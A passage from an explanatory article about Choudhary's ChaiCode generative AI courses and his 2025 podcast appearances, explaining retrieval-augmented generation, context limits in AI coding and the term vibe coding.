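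freeCodeCamp also links to Choudhary's TEDx talk, *The secrets of modern time management*. TEDx events are local conferences that independent organisers run under a licence from TED. Choudhary returned to the subject for about five minutes near the end of the podcast.

### Teaching programming alongside AI

The generative AI cohorts are for developers who want to use existing models in their own software. ChaiCode says it leaves out most of the mathematics and focuses on building products. The five projects in the first Python course were a legal document assistant, a chart builder, a résumé critic, a candidate search tool and a chatbot that answers questions about a website.

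Several of these can use retrieval-augmented generation, one of the main techniques on the syllabus. The program splits a long document into short passages, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a database. When a user asks a question, the program converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and sends them to the language model along with the question. The model can then answer from the document instead of relying only on its training.

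The syllabus also covers how to protect personal data, filter harmful instructions and make an AI agent wait for a person's approval before acting. The models it lists, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, now have much stronger successors, but a student could switch to those without redesigning most of these projects.

Choudhary and freeCodeCamp's founder, Quincy Larson, spent the first 17 minutes of their interview on AI. They discussed the limits of AI in building a robust codebase (all the code that makes up a piece of software), including cost and context. Context here usually means the amount of text a model can process at once. If a program is too large to fit, the model may change one file without accounting for another that depends on it. They also talked about the style of AI-written code, the gap between hype and reality in coding agents, and the need for human oversight, before turning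 to why people should still learn to code.

AI agents have become far better at working on large programs since June 2025, so the interview is a poor guide to what they can do now. It is still a useful record of what Choudhary thought worth discussing in mid-2025. Choudhary sells programming courses, and so had a commercial interest in the last topic.

Choudhary talked about AI again that November on The Developer's Journey, a podcast for software engineers, in an episode titled *Let the people enjoy the vibe coding*. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI in ordinary language and accepting the code it writes with little or no checking. If the title reflects Choudhary's view, they were happy for people to work that way, at least for fun.
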